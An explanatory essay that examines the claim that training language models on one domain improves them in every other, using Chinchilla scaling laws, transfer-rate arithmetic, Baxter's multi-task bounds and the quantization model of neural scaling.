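# Does training data from one domain improve a model in every other domain?

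## How language models learn from data, and what scaling laws measure

A common argument about AI progress holds that different kinds of data share structure, so training a language model on one kind should improve it on every other kind. Python code should help with tax law, for example, and tax law should help a little with Swahili. The total gain from training on several kinds of data should also exceed the sum of the gains from each kind alone. If the argument is right, developers who run out of data in one field can use data from other fields instead, and models should improve even in subjects with almost no text. Much of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing how language models learn and what the formulas leave out.

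### Tokens, loss and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

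Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "Water boils at 100" and the model has read only "Water". It gives "boils" a probability of 0.1, then "at" 0.9, then "100" 0.5. The three losses are 2.30, 0.11 and 0.69, which average 1.03. If more training raises the first probability to 0.2, the average falls to 0.80. Lower is better, and zero would mean complete certainty about every correct token. No model reaches zero on ordinary text, because such text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", for example, even a perfect predictor can only divide probability among possible names.

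Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that turn the input text into those probabilities. In pretraining, a program feeds the model batches of text from a very large collection, computes the loss on each batch and nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a procedure such as a test suite for code scores them, and the adjustments make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scaling laws below describe pretraining and may not fully carry over to a model after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

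### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss followed a power law: multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by another fixed factor, as long as the model was large enough. By their fit, ten times as much data reduces the loss to about 80 per cent of its earlier value, and doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, reduces it to 95 per cent. Their formulas let the loss fall towards zero, though they noted that performance must level off before then.

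Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor. At DeepMind they trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Researchers now usually call the result the Chinchilla law, after the model that came out of the project:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited sample of text for a limited number of steps. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and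 b = 0.28.

The model term and the data term make up the reducible loss, the part that a larger model or more data could remove. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 0.083 for the model term and 0.163 for the data term. The predicted loss is about 1.94, of which about 0.25 is reducible.

The return on extra data depends on b. With b = 0.28, ten times the data multiplies the data term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. Starting from 10 billion tokens, the sums come out like this:

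| Training tokens | Data term | Loss removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.65 | – |
| 100 billion | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 1 trillion | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 trillion | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first step in the table adds 90 billion tokens and the last adds 9 trillion, but the last step yields less than a third of the first step's gain. Returns to total data therefore diminish steeply. In *Lecture 20* of an MIT course on deep learning, Isola (2024) takes this as a sign that many training examples are highly redundant. If they are, a token from an unfamiliar domain might help more than the curve suggests, because it is less likely to repeat what the model has already learned. It might also help less, because it may have little bearing on the text used to measure the loss. The curve can't show which is the case, because it tracks the amount of data, while the argument about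 shared structure concerns the data's variety.

The fitted values are less certain than their three significant figures suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) refitted the same formula to 240 data points recovered from a published chart of the 2022 runs, and got a data exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82. With that exponent, ten times the data multiplies the data term by about 0.43. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, as the 2022 team later confirmed, and the 2022 paper had also rounded the exponent enough to make the fit worse. The new fit gives the Chinchilla model a reducible loss of about 0.16, compared with 0.25 in the old one. Both fits show diminishing returns. Researchers can't observe the floor, E, directly and infer it by extending a curve, so any estimate of how much loss "remains"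 in a model depends on which curve they extend.

### What the laws are for now

Both papers address how large a model to train, and on how much data, with a fixed amount of computing power. Under the 2020 laws, ten times the computing power called for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and attributed part of the disagreement to how the earlier experiments had scheduled the size of the training steps. They tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much data, and it beat Gopher on nearly all of their evaluations.

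That result gave the field a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which developers now break on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule minimises loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model trained on far more tokens than the rule suggests is cheap to run, which matters a great deal to a company with many users.

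Researchers still use the formula, mainly for planning. They train a few small models, fit the curve and extrapolate. *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), for instance, fits it to models of 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In most of the comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), a newer formula predicts the loss of unseen training runs more accurately than Chinchilla's does. The constants also vary with the data. In experiments on small models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that one of the fitted exponents shifts steadily with how unpredictable the dataset is. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training set-up, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. A value like b = 0.28 therefore belongs to a particular dataset and a particular fit.

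### One count for all tokens

D in the Chinchilla law counts tokens regardless of their source, so a token of Python and a token from a novel each add one. In the 2022 experiments, 45 per cent of the text came from a web collection called MassiveWeb, 30 per cent from books, 10 per cent from C4 (a filtered web crawl), 10 per cent from news, 4 per cent from the code site GitHub and 1 per cent from Wikipedia. Such a set of shares is called a mixture. All the runs behind the fitted formula used the same mixture, and the loss in the formula is the training loss on that mixture.

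With the mixture held fixed, fitting curves to the results can't show whether the code improved the model's prose. That would require a second set of runs with the code left out or replaced. Hoffmann and colleagues ran a smaller analysis on C4 alone and on GitHub code alone, and found that the best split of compute between model size and amount of data was nearly the same for both. Because each of these runs used only one dataset, they don't show whether training on either one improves a model's performance on the other.

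The loss on a mixture is the average of the losses on its domains, weighted by their shares, so it can fall even when the loss on one domain rises. Suppose a mixture is 96 per cent web text and 4 per cent code, and a change in training lowers the loss on web text by 0.05 but raises the loss on code by 0.5. The overall loss falls by 0.028, although the model has become far worse at code. The average also hides uneven progress within ordinary text. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), which draws on over 110 training runs, reports that the loss on individual tokens drops at different times during training, and that the smooth overall curve mostly reflects how many tokens the model learns at each stage.

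"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) comes closest to addressing transfer, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also measured their loss on books, Wikipedia and a general web crawl. Loss on these other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as loss on the training distribution fell. This supports the first step of the argument, since models that got better at predicting web pages also got better at predicting books. But these datasets are all ordinary prose and very similar to one another. The experiment also didn't compare these models with ones trained on books, so it doesn't show how much a token of web text improves the prediction of books compared with a token from a book.

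The standard scaling law has no term for how training on data from one domain affects performance in another. Researchers have since fitted laws that distinguish between domains, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits the Chinchilla formula separately to individual benchmarks.

### Where domains come from

A domain is a recognisable kind of data or task, such as Python code, Swahili text or tax law. Researchers decide where one domain ends and another begins. In *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers choose training data, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) write that a domain is "not an intrinsic attribute of a data point". In practice, researchers divide the data into groups, treat each group as a domain, and give it a share of the training mixture.

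Researchers sorted the same 115,839 documents in three ways to test how much the choice of partition matters. The first used the source of each document (seven categories). The second grouped documents by meaning, using a separate model that places similar texts near each other. The third grouped them by the direction in which each document would push a language model's parameters during training. The groupings differed substantially, and those based on meaning and on parameter changes agreed with each other even less than either agreed with the source labels. The parameter changes came from a single small model, so the details are tentative. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that training on one subject will help with another just because the two look alike, since texts that are close in meaning need not have similar effects on the model.

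The number of domains in a dataset depends on how researchers divide it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes grouping the 22 sources of the Pile, a widely used open dataset, by hand into 9 domains. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and by format, which gives 576 combinations. *LinMix* (2026) divides a single web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 domains in some experiments and 288 in others. Researchers can also draw a boundary between domains that barely differ. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) presents a tool that estimates a model's training mixture. The tool's accuracy fell from 95 to 42 per cent when the researchers treated Common Crawl and C4, a filtered part of Common Crawl, as separate domains.

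How much this changes results is less clear. In the experiments of *AC-ODM* (2025), a method for adjusting the mixture during training, merging the Pile's 22 domains into 11 and then 5 made the model's predictions steadily worse. The paper's explanation is that helpful and harmful effects between domains can cancel out when those domains are grouped together. But *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results improved as the number of domains rose from 7 to 11 and then got markedly worse. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) found that its main conclusions held with either 7 or 15 categories, but cautions that very fine partitions leave many domains with shares too small to estimate their effect. All three papers tested methods for choosing a mixture, so their results are only indirect evidence about transfer.

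The argument about shared structure has a more basic problem, because whether a result counts as transfer between domains depends on how a domain is defined. If training on Python improves a model's Java, a researcher who treats all code as one domain will record ordinary progress within it, while one who treats each programming language as a domain will record the same result as transfer. Any claim about how benefits grow with the number of domains has the same problem, since the *LinMix* corpus contains 24 domains or 288, depending on how they are defined.

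## The claim stated exactly, and what "superlinear" can mean

For any given division of the data into domains, the argument about shared structure has four steps:

1. Different domains share patterns. Python code and tax law, for example, both nest conditions inside other conditions.
2. A neural network learns a shared pattern once and reuses it wherever it applies.
3. Training data for any domain therefore improves the model in every domain.
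4. The total benefit across domains therefore grows faster than the number of domains, so that twice as many domains bring more than twice the benefit. In this sense the benefit is superlinear in its parts.

Even if domains share patterns and models reuse them, the conclusion could still be false. If a model has already learned nested conditions thoroughly from Python, it has nothing left to learn about them from tax law, so training on tax law won't improve how it handles them in Python. More generally, a second domain can add less when the model has already learned the shared pattern well from the first.

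Reusing what domains have in common saves data. Suppose that learning what ten domains share takes 8 billion tokens, and learning what is specific to each takes another 2 billion. Ten separate models would need 100 billion tokens in total, while one model that learns the shared part once would need 28 billion. Each domain after the first adds the same 8 billion tokens to the saving, so even perfect reuse can give a benefit that grows only linearly with the number of domains, and each domain still needs its own 2 billion tokens. For the total benefit to keep accelerating, each new domain must keep improving the model in all the domains it has already learned.

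### Where the idea comes from

No single author appears to have stated all four steps. Writers on scaling have defended some of them, especially the idea that a large network with varied training data will find general rules, because rules take less space to store than memorised examples. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen, is a well-known statement of that idea. It discusses GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had just announced.

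Branwen gives addition as one example. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general method for adding would take up, so memorising is easier when there is little data. But text from across the internet contains far more sums than that. Memorising them all would take up an enormous amount of the network's capacity (what a model of a given size can store and compute), and eventually the general method predicts the text better while using less of it. The same pressure should favour methods that work across many tasks over a separate method for each.

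This kind of reuse depends on variety, and Branwen mentions a case in which too little variety did harm. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to solve levels they had never seen. If domains work like game levels, adding one might hurt at first and help a great deal later. That improvement would also be superlinear, but it would come from crossing a threshold and might not continue afterwards. Branwen gives no threshold for text, and acknowledges that rare problems may offer too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answers. In a domain full of such problems, a model would gain little from training on other domains.

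The essay also separates a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. The weak version, which Branwen attributes to DeepMind, is that size matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) uses the same two labels differently. Its weak hypothesis is that a model's error falls as a power law of computing power, and its strong one is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that experiments could refute the weak version but not the strong one, because the strong one doesn't predict exactly which abilities will emerge or when.

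These hypotheses all concern size and computing power, and none requires transfer between domains. Someone could accept either strong version and still deny that training on tax law improves a model's Swahili, since a large enough network might learn each domain from that domain's own text. So support for scaling shouldn't count as support for the four-step argument. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still holds the hypothesis he held in 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", but that alone doesn't commit him to superlinear gains across domains. Some people now hope that breadth will bring generalisation in reinforcement learning too. Mechanize argued in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, from July 2025, that meaningful generalisation will take training tasks equivalent to tens of thousands of years of experience.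 Mechanize builds such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist, an early sceptic of scaling, agreed that more data and computing power would keep lowering the loss, that the loss might fall to the limit set by the randomness of text, and that a model at that limit would have a large share of human abilities. But the blogger questioned whether models would become smarter fast enough to matter before reaching that limit.

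The same post observes that larger models are better at everything at once. This can look like transfer even if a larger model is only learning more from each domain's own examples, since a web-scale training set contains examples of nearly everything. To nost, GPT's successes and failures looked like "the products of barely-coupled subsystems". In a comment on the post, janus described a small test that supports this view. GPT-3 sorted lists of five integers correctly 28 per cent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, 50 per cent when the prompt gave ten examples, and 76 per cent when it imitated Python documentation. The Python-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort. GPT-3 evidently could sort, but did so much more reliably when the prompt looked like code. That is hard to reconcile with a pattern learned once and reused everywhere. The test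 was informal and the model is now six years old. Janus expected larger models to be more unified, and nost no longer endorsed every claim in the draft by the time it appeared.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay based largely on intuition by its own account, comes close to the premise about reuse. It argues that web text describes the same concept hundreds of times in slightly different ways, so fitting the shared structure takes fewer parameters than fitting every instance. For skills that rarely appear on the web, such as solving novel mathematical problems, getting better at predicting general web text should still help, but the slope of the improvement becomes "extremely low". AI developers therefore pay people to produce examples of rare skills, or generate the examples artificially, which suggests that ordinary web text doesn't work nearly as well.

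*The Data Scaling Hypothesis*, a short post, makes the broader claim that the quality and quantity of data are by far the most important influence on a model's performance. It leaves open whether data from one domain help in another, but its own counterexample is relevant to that question. In 3-SAT, a standard computer science puzzle, the solver must find true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A program can generate unlimited puzzles of this kind with their solutions, but nobody expects any architecture to learn from them how to solve all problems of this difficulty. If unlimited 3-SAT data can't teach a model to do that, adding data from another domain, such as Swahili text, won't either. Training data help only with patterns that the model can learn and has enough computation to apply.

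### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that data from one domain help in another can mean several things, which we can distinguish using a transfer rate, t. This is the number of tokens of a domain's own data that one token from another domain is worth. If t from Python to tax law is 0.1, ten tokens of Python lower the loss on tax law as much as one token of tax law would. The rate from tax law to Python may be different, so ten domains have 90 rates between them.

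On the strongest reading, every domain helps every other, so all 90 rates are positive. A single negative rate would refute this, and negative rates are easy to imagine. *On AI Scaling*, a longer post on the importance of data, describes a hypothetical chess model trained on the moves of strong club players, rated 2000. The model gets worse if it is then trained on the moves of players rated 1000. Both sets of moves come from chess, so even closely related data may not help.

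A more moderate reading is that domains help each other on average. The average of the 90 rates is then above zero, though some domains may harm others. This could justify training one general model, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit to a user who cares about a single domain.

The weakest reading is that training data from some domains improves a model in some others. This is very likely true, and useful to anyone who knows which domains help which. But unless those pairs are named in advance, almost any result would be compatible with the claim, the same defect that Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found in their strong scaling hypothesis. This reading also gives no reason to expect gains in untested domains.

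Domains can also share a network without helping each other. In *Universal representations* (2017), a single network learned several very different kinds of image, including sketches, plankton and handwritten digits, as well as or better than specialised networks. The researchers had to normalise the information in the network carefully, for example with separate scaling factors for each domain. Where the shared network only matched the specialised ones, it saved parameters, but that is not evidence that training on sketches improved its performance on plankton.

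### Adding domains

The arithmetic behind "superlinear" is simplest if every pair of domains has the same positive transfer rate. Take K domains with D tokens each. A model trained on all of them has, for any one domain, D tokens of that domain's own data and (K − 1)D tokens from elsewhere, each worth t. Its effective data, meaning the amount of the domain's own data that would have produced the same loss, is

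D + t(K − 1)D = D(1 + t(K − 1))

Adding this up over all K domains gives KD(1 + t(K − 1)). For large K, this is roughly tDK², so doubling the number of domains roughly quadruples the total.

With ten domains and t = 0.1, each domain has 1.9D of effective data, so the total is 19D from 10D tokens of text. The extra 9D comes from counting each token in full for its own domain and at a tenth for each of the nine others.

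The effect on loss is much smaller. Suppose the Chinchilla law's data term, B/D^b, applies to each domain separately, with effective data in place of D and the original exponent of 0.28. Going from D to 1.9D multiplies the term by 1.9^−0.28, a fall of about 16 per cent. With the exponent of 0.366 from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the fall is 21 per cent. The table uses 0.28, with t still at 0.1.

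| Number of domains | Effective data per domain | Total effective data | Data term, compared with training on one domain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | 100% |
| 10 | 1.9D | 19D | 84% |
| 100 | 10.9D | 1,090D | 51% |
| 1,000 | 100.9D | 100,900D | 27% |

Going from 100 domains to 1,000 multiplies the total effective data by more than 90, but the data term in each domain only falls by about half. For large K, that term shrinks as K^−0.28, the same rate as with more of the domain's own text. For a given domain, adding a second domain removes 2.6 per cent of the original data term, and adding the hundredth removes about 0.13 per cent. Effective data can therefore grow superlinearly while the loss shows diminishing returns. A forecast of ability made directly from total effective data omits the exponent that relates data to loss.

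The total loss removed across all domains gives a result in between, with a benefit that is superlinear at first and then close to linear. Measured in units of one domain's original data term, the total is 1.6 for ten domains, 49 for a hundred and 725 for a thousand. It grows about 30-fold from ten domains to a hundred and about 15-fold from a hundred to a thousand. For later tenfold increases in K, the growth approaches 10-fold, because no domain can lose more than its whole data term.

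The K² result also requires each new domain to be as useful to all the existing ones as they are to each other. Suppose instead that each domain benefits from only four closely related domains, each with t = 0.1. Its effective data is then 1.4D whether the training set contains ten domains or a thousand, and the total grows in proportion to K. A positive average transfer rate isn't enough for accelerating growth, since the average over all pairs would fall towards zero as unrelated domains were added. Even if Java helps Python a great deal, the thousandth domain may not help the other 999.

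In the effective-data model, a token of Python is worth 0.1 tokens of tax law no matter what else is in the training set. Contributions to effective data therefore add up, and the K² comes from counting each token's usefulness in many domains. This involves no synergy between domains. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) counts synergy as positive when the joint contribution of several domains exceeds the sum of their separate contributions, and calls it interference when the joint contribution falls short.

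If researchers measure the contributions in loss, the same model even appears to show interference. Each of the nine other domains would lower a domain's data term by 2.6 per cent on its own, which adds up to about 24 per cent. Together they lower it by only 16 per cent, purely because of diminishing returns. Researchers testing for synergy have to allow for diminishing returns before they can attribute a shortfall to interference between domains.

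### Dividing a fixed budget

So far every new domain has brought its own D tokens, so the training set has grown with K. Developers often face a different choice, in which they can afford a fixed number of tokens, T, and must decide how to divide them. If they split the budget equally, each domain gets T/K tokens of its own and (K − 1)T/K from elsewhere. Its effective data is

T/K + t(K − 1)T/K = T(t + (1 − t)/K)

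With more than one domain, effective data per domain is below T whenever t is below 1. With ten domains and t = 0.1, it is 0.19T. A specialist model trained on T tokens from one domain would have more than five times as much, and the general model's data term in that domain would be about 59 per cent higher than the specialist's. As the number of domains grows, effective data per domain falls towards tT, which is a tenth of the budget in this example.

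Adding foreign data to a domain's existing data therefore helps that domain if t is above zero, but replacing the domain's own data with foreign data helps only if t is above 1. A t above 1 would mean, for example, that a token of Python teaches a model more about tax law than a token of tax law does. If an experiment adds code to a training set and finds better results on legal text, that is evidence that t is above zero, but it doesn't show whether t is above 1.

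A developer who needs all ten domains can still gain from training one general model, as long as it has the capacity for all of them. Ten specialists that split the budget T equally would have T/10 tokens each, while the general model would have 0.19T effective tokens per domain. A developer who needs only one domain should use the whole budget on it until its data run out. After that, text from other domains may be the best data available, but at t = 0.1 each effective token takes ten tokens of training, so doubling the effective data of a domain with 10 billion tokens would take 100 billion tokens from elsewhere.

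The fixed-budget formula also shows that t depends on how researchers divide the data. With t = 0.1, the formula gives about 0.14T of effective data per domain if the *LinMix* corpus is split into 24 domains, and 0.10T if it is split into 288. The text and training are the same either way, so t can't be 0.1 for both splits. Finer splits put closely related texts into different domains, so the average transfer rate between domains should rise with the number of domains. A value of t therefore means little unless the domains are described, and relabelling the same text can't produce K² growth.

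### What a single transfer rate assumes

The model makes the four-step argument as strong as it can be by giving every pair of domains the same positive rate. An average can hide large differences between rates. Suppose that 81 of the 90 rates between ten domains are 0.12, and that the other nine, all the rates into one domain, are −0.08. The average is still 0.1 and the total effective data is still 19D. Nine of the domains have effective data of 2.08D each, but the tenth has only 0.28D, so it would do much better with a model trained only on its own data.

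A constant rate also means that the billionth foreign token adds as much effective data as the first, which leads to strange predictions for rare domains. At t = 0.1, a language with 1 million tokens in a training set of 10 trillion would have about 1 trillion tokens of effective data, nearly all of it from other domains. A domain with 1 trillion tokens would have 1.9 trillion. The rare language's data term would be only about 20 per cent higher than the larger domain's, even though it has a millionth as much text.

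If that were right, developers would hardly need to collect text in rare languages or pay experts for examples of rare skills. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* reports an "extremely low" slope, which suggests instead that t is far smaller for rare skills or that it shrinks as foreign data accumulate. The redundancy problem would explain shrinkage, since foreign text can teach the shared patterns only once and can't supply a rare language's vocabulary. Until experiments show otherwise, a transfer rate applies only to the pair of domains, amount of data and model size for which it was measured.

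## Why different domains might share learnable structure

The first two steps of the argument are that different domains share patterns, and that a network learns a shared pattern once and reuses it. Whether Python and tax law share patterns is an empirical question. If they do, we can use mathematics to establish how much data a learner would save and where the saving would stop.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

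A sceptic might try to refute the argument with the no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert published in 1996. They show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods are equally good at predicting cases they haven't seen, averaged over all the patterns.

Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, and a learner has seen the right answers for six of them. The other two answers could be 00, 01, 10 or 11, and all four fit what the learner has seen. If the four are equally likely, any prediction for either input, including a neural network's, has an even chance of being right.

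Suppose the six inputs come from Python and the other two from tax law. The Python answers carry no information about tax law, and adding more of them would not change that. So any proof that training on one domain improves a model in every other needs an assumption about the data as well as facts about neural networks.

The usual reply is that real data aren't drawn uniformly from all possible data. Almost every possible dataset is noise. No compression method can shorten more than about one in a thousand strings of 0s and 1s of a given length by more than ten digits, because there are too few shorter strings. Text is much more predictable. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 1.94 for the Chinchilla model. The two projects used different vocabularies,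 but that explains very little of the gap.

This answers the sceptic's objection but doesn't prove the argument. A low loss means that text has patterns a network can learn, but Python and tax law could both be highly regular and still have little in common. The theorems don't establish whether learning transfers between real domains, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Splitting the cost of shared features

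In the 1990s, Jonathan Baxter worked out what a learner gains when its tasks have something in common. His learner is given many tasks and searches for one representation, a set of features computed from the input, that suits all of them. In handwriting recognition, for example, correcting for small rotations and shifts helps with every letter. Once the learner has found that correction, each letter needs only a small extra part that links the features to that letter.

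Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, proved that the number of examples needed per task, m, then follows

m = O(a + b/n)

Here n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b is the number of examples needed to find those features. (These are not the exponents a and b in the Chinchilla law.) The O means that the formula holds up to a constant factor. A learner that treats every task separately needs O(a + b) examples for each, so sharing features divides b among the tasks but does not reduce a.

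The earlier example, with 8 billion tokens for the shared part and 2 billion for each domain's own part, has this form. Ten domains need 2.8 billion tokens each, a hundred need 2.08 billion each, and the figure never falls below 2 billion, however many domains there are. The saving is large when b is much larger than a, which Baxter argued was the case for speech and character recognition. Baxter's PhD thesis, also called *Learning Internal Representations* (posted online in 2019), concludes that a learner should take on as many related tasks as possible.

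How related the tasks must be is clearer in a more general version of the theory, which Baxter gave in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (posted online in 2011), a paper from 2000. There the number of examples per task is proportional to

(1/n) log C

where C is roughly the number of meaningfully different combinations of solutions, one for each task, that the learner could end up with. Suppose first that the tasks share nothing and that each has 1,000 possible solutions. Then n tasks have 1,000^n combinations. The logarithm is n log 1,000, and dividing by n leaves log 1,000, or 6.9, however many tasks there are. Learning them together saves nothing.

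Suppose instead that all the tasks must use the same features, that there are 1,000 possible sets of features, and that each task has 10 possible solutions once the features are fixed. There are now at most 1,000 × 10^n combinations, and the formula gives log 10 + (log 1,000)/n, which again has the form a + b/n, with a = 2.3 and b = 6.9. The figure per task is 9.2 for one task and 3.0 for ten. The reduction comes entirely from requiring the tasks to use the same features. For one class of neural-network features, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form, so in that case no learner could avoid the term a.

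The theorem assumes that all the tasks come from one "environment", which is a probability distribution over tasks. Recognising handwritten characters would be one environment and recognising faces another. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a learner developed a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, and the researchers then used it unchanged for learning 2,600 new ones. All 3,000 tasks were of the same kind, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about a task from outside the environment. Applying it to Python, tax law and Swahili would require assuming that they belong to one environment, which is the first step of the argument and which the theorem does not establish.

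Even within an environment, the theorem guarantees only that, with enough tasks and examples, the average error on new tasks will probably be little worse than the error on the training tasks. If no set of features suits all the training tasks, that error is already high and the guarantee is of little use. The guarantee also covers only the average. If the average error is at most 2 per cent, up to one task in ten could still have an error of 20 per cent or more, and Baxter points out that the result doesn't rule out very bad performance on some tasks. The theorem therefore fits the moderate reading of the claim, that domains help each other on average, but doesn't support the reading that every domain helps every other.

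### Skills with a minimum number of examples

Baxter's formula doesn't specify what the shared features are or in what order a network would find them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. A quantum is a fact, a method or other basic skill. Some quanta help with prediction far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

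In the simplest version of the hypothesis, a model learns a skill once its training set contains at least τ examples that use it. Skill frequency follows a power law, with the kth most common skill helping on a fraction of examples proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model trained on D examples therefore learns a number of skills proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), starting with the most common. The remaining reducible loss comes from the rarer skills it has not learned, and falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). If α is 0.4, ten times as much data lets the model learn about 5.2 times as many skills and cuts the remaining reducible loss to 52 per cent of its previous value. The loss falls smoothly because it averages over very many small, sudden improvements.

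Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks. Each input was a string of 0s and 1s, and each subtask was to work out whether the number of 1s in three particular positions was odd or even. Extra digits indicated which subtask applied. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. As the researchers added data, the networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss still followed a smooth power law.

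The subtasks in this experiment were independent, so knowing which three positions matter in one is no help with another. Yet the average loss fell along the kind of curve that language models produce, so a smooth scaling law can evidently arise from many unrelated skills with no transfer between them. With α = 0.4, the predicted data exponent is 0.29, close to the Chinchilla law's 0.28, but this is a coincidence because the researchers chose α themselves.

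The evidence from real language models is more tentative. Michaud and colleagues collected 10,000 tokens that a small model, with 19 million non-embedding parameters, predicted correctly and confidently. They grouped these tokens by the direction in which training on each would move the model's parameters. In one group, the model had to continue numerical sequences, and the correct tokens were many different numbers. We would expect such a group if the model had learned a general method and was reusing it, as the second step of the argument requires. However, similar parameter updates are only indirect evidence of a shared mechanism, and the researchers call their method "neither very principled nor scalable".

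Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the hypothesis predicted. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so their measurement is compatible with the prediction but also with many other values. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in a single jump. This fits the hypothesis if most tokens depend on many skills, though the researchers acknowledge that learning might instead be gradual. They consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

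### How pooling can create synergy, and where it stops

If skills do have thresholds, the gain from training on several domains together can exceed the sum of the gains from training on each alone, which is synergy in the strict sense. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a certain skill, and 50 domains contain 40 examples each. A model trained on any one of these domains never learns the skill, but a model trained on all 50 sees 2,000 examples and does.

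The same example shows the limits of the effect. With 24 domains the pool holds 960 examples, and no domain benefits. The 25th domain brings the total to 1,000, and the model improves in all 25 at once. Each domain added after that benefits from the skill but doesn't improve the others, where the model already has it. Total benefit is superlinear only at the threshold and then grows in proportion to the number of domains. Rarer shared skills may cross their own thresholds later. A skill with four examples per domain would need 250 domains, but it would come up a tenth as often as the first skill, so learning it would lower the loss in each domain by roughly a tenth as much.

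If only one of the 50 domains uses a skill, again with 40 examples, the model never learns it, because the other 49 domains contain no examples of it. The model would need more data from that one domain, and adding a thousand more domains that don't use the skill wouldn't help.

This suggests a correction to the earlier arithmetic, which valued every foreign token at a constant 0.1 home tokens. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of each domain's data term comes from skills that all the domains use equally, and the rest from skills that no other domain uses. Pooling K domains of equal size gives the model K times as many examples of the shared skills but no more of the others. With the Chinchilla exponent, the data term falls to (0.3 × K^−0.28 + 0.7) times its original value. The 30 per cent is arbitrary, but whatever the shared fraction, adding domains can't reduce the data term below the fraction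 that isn't shared.

| Number of domains | Data term with a constant transfer rate of 0.1 | Data term with 30% shared skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 86% |
| 100 | 51% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 74% |

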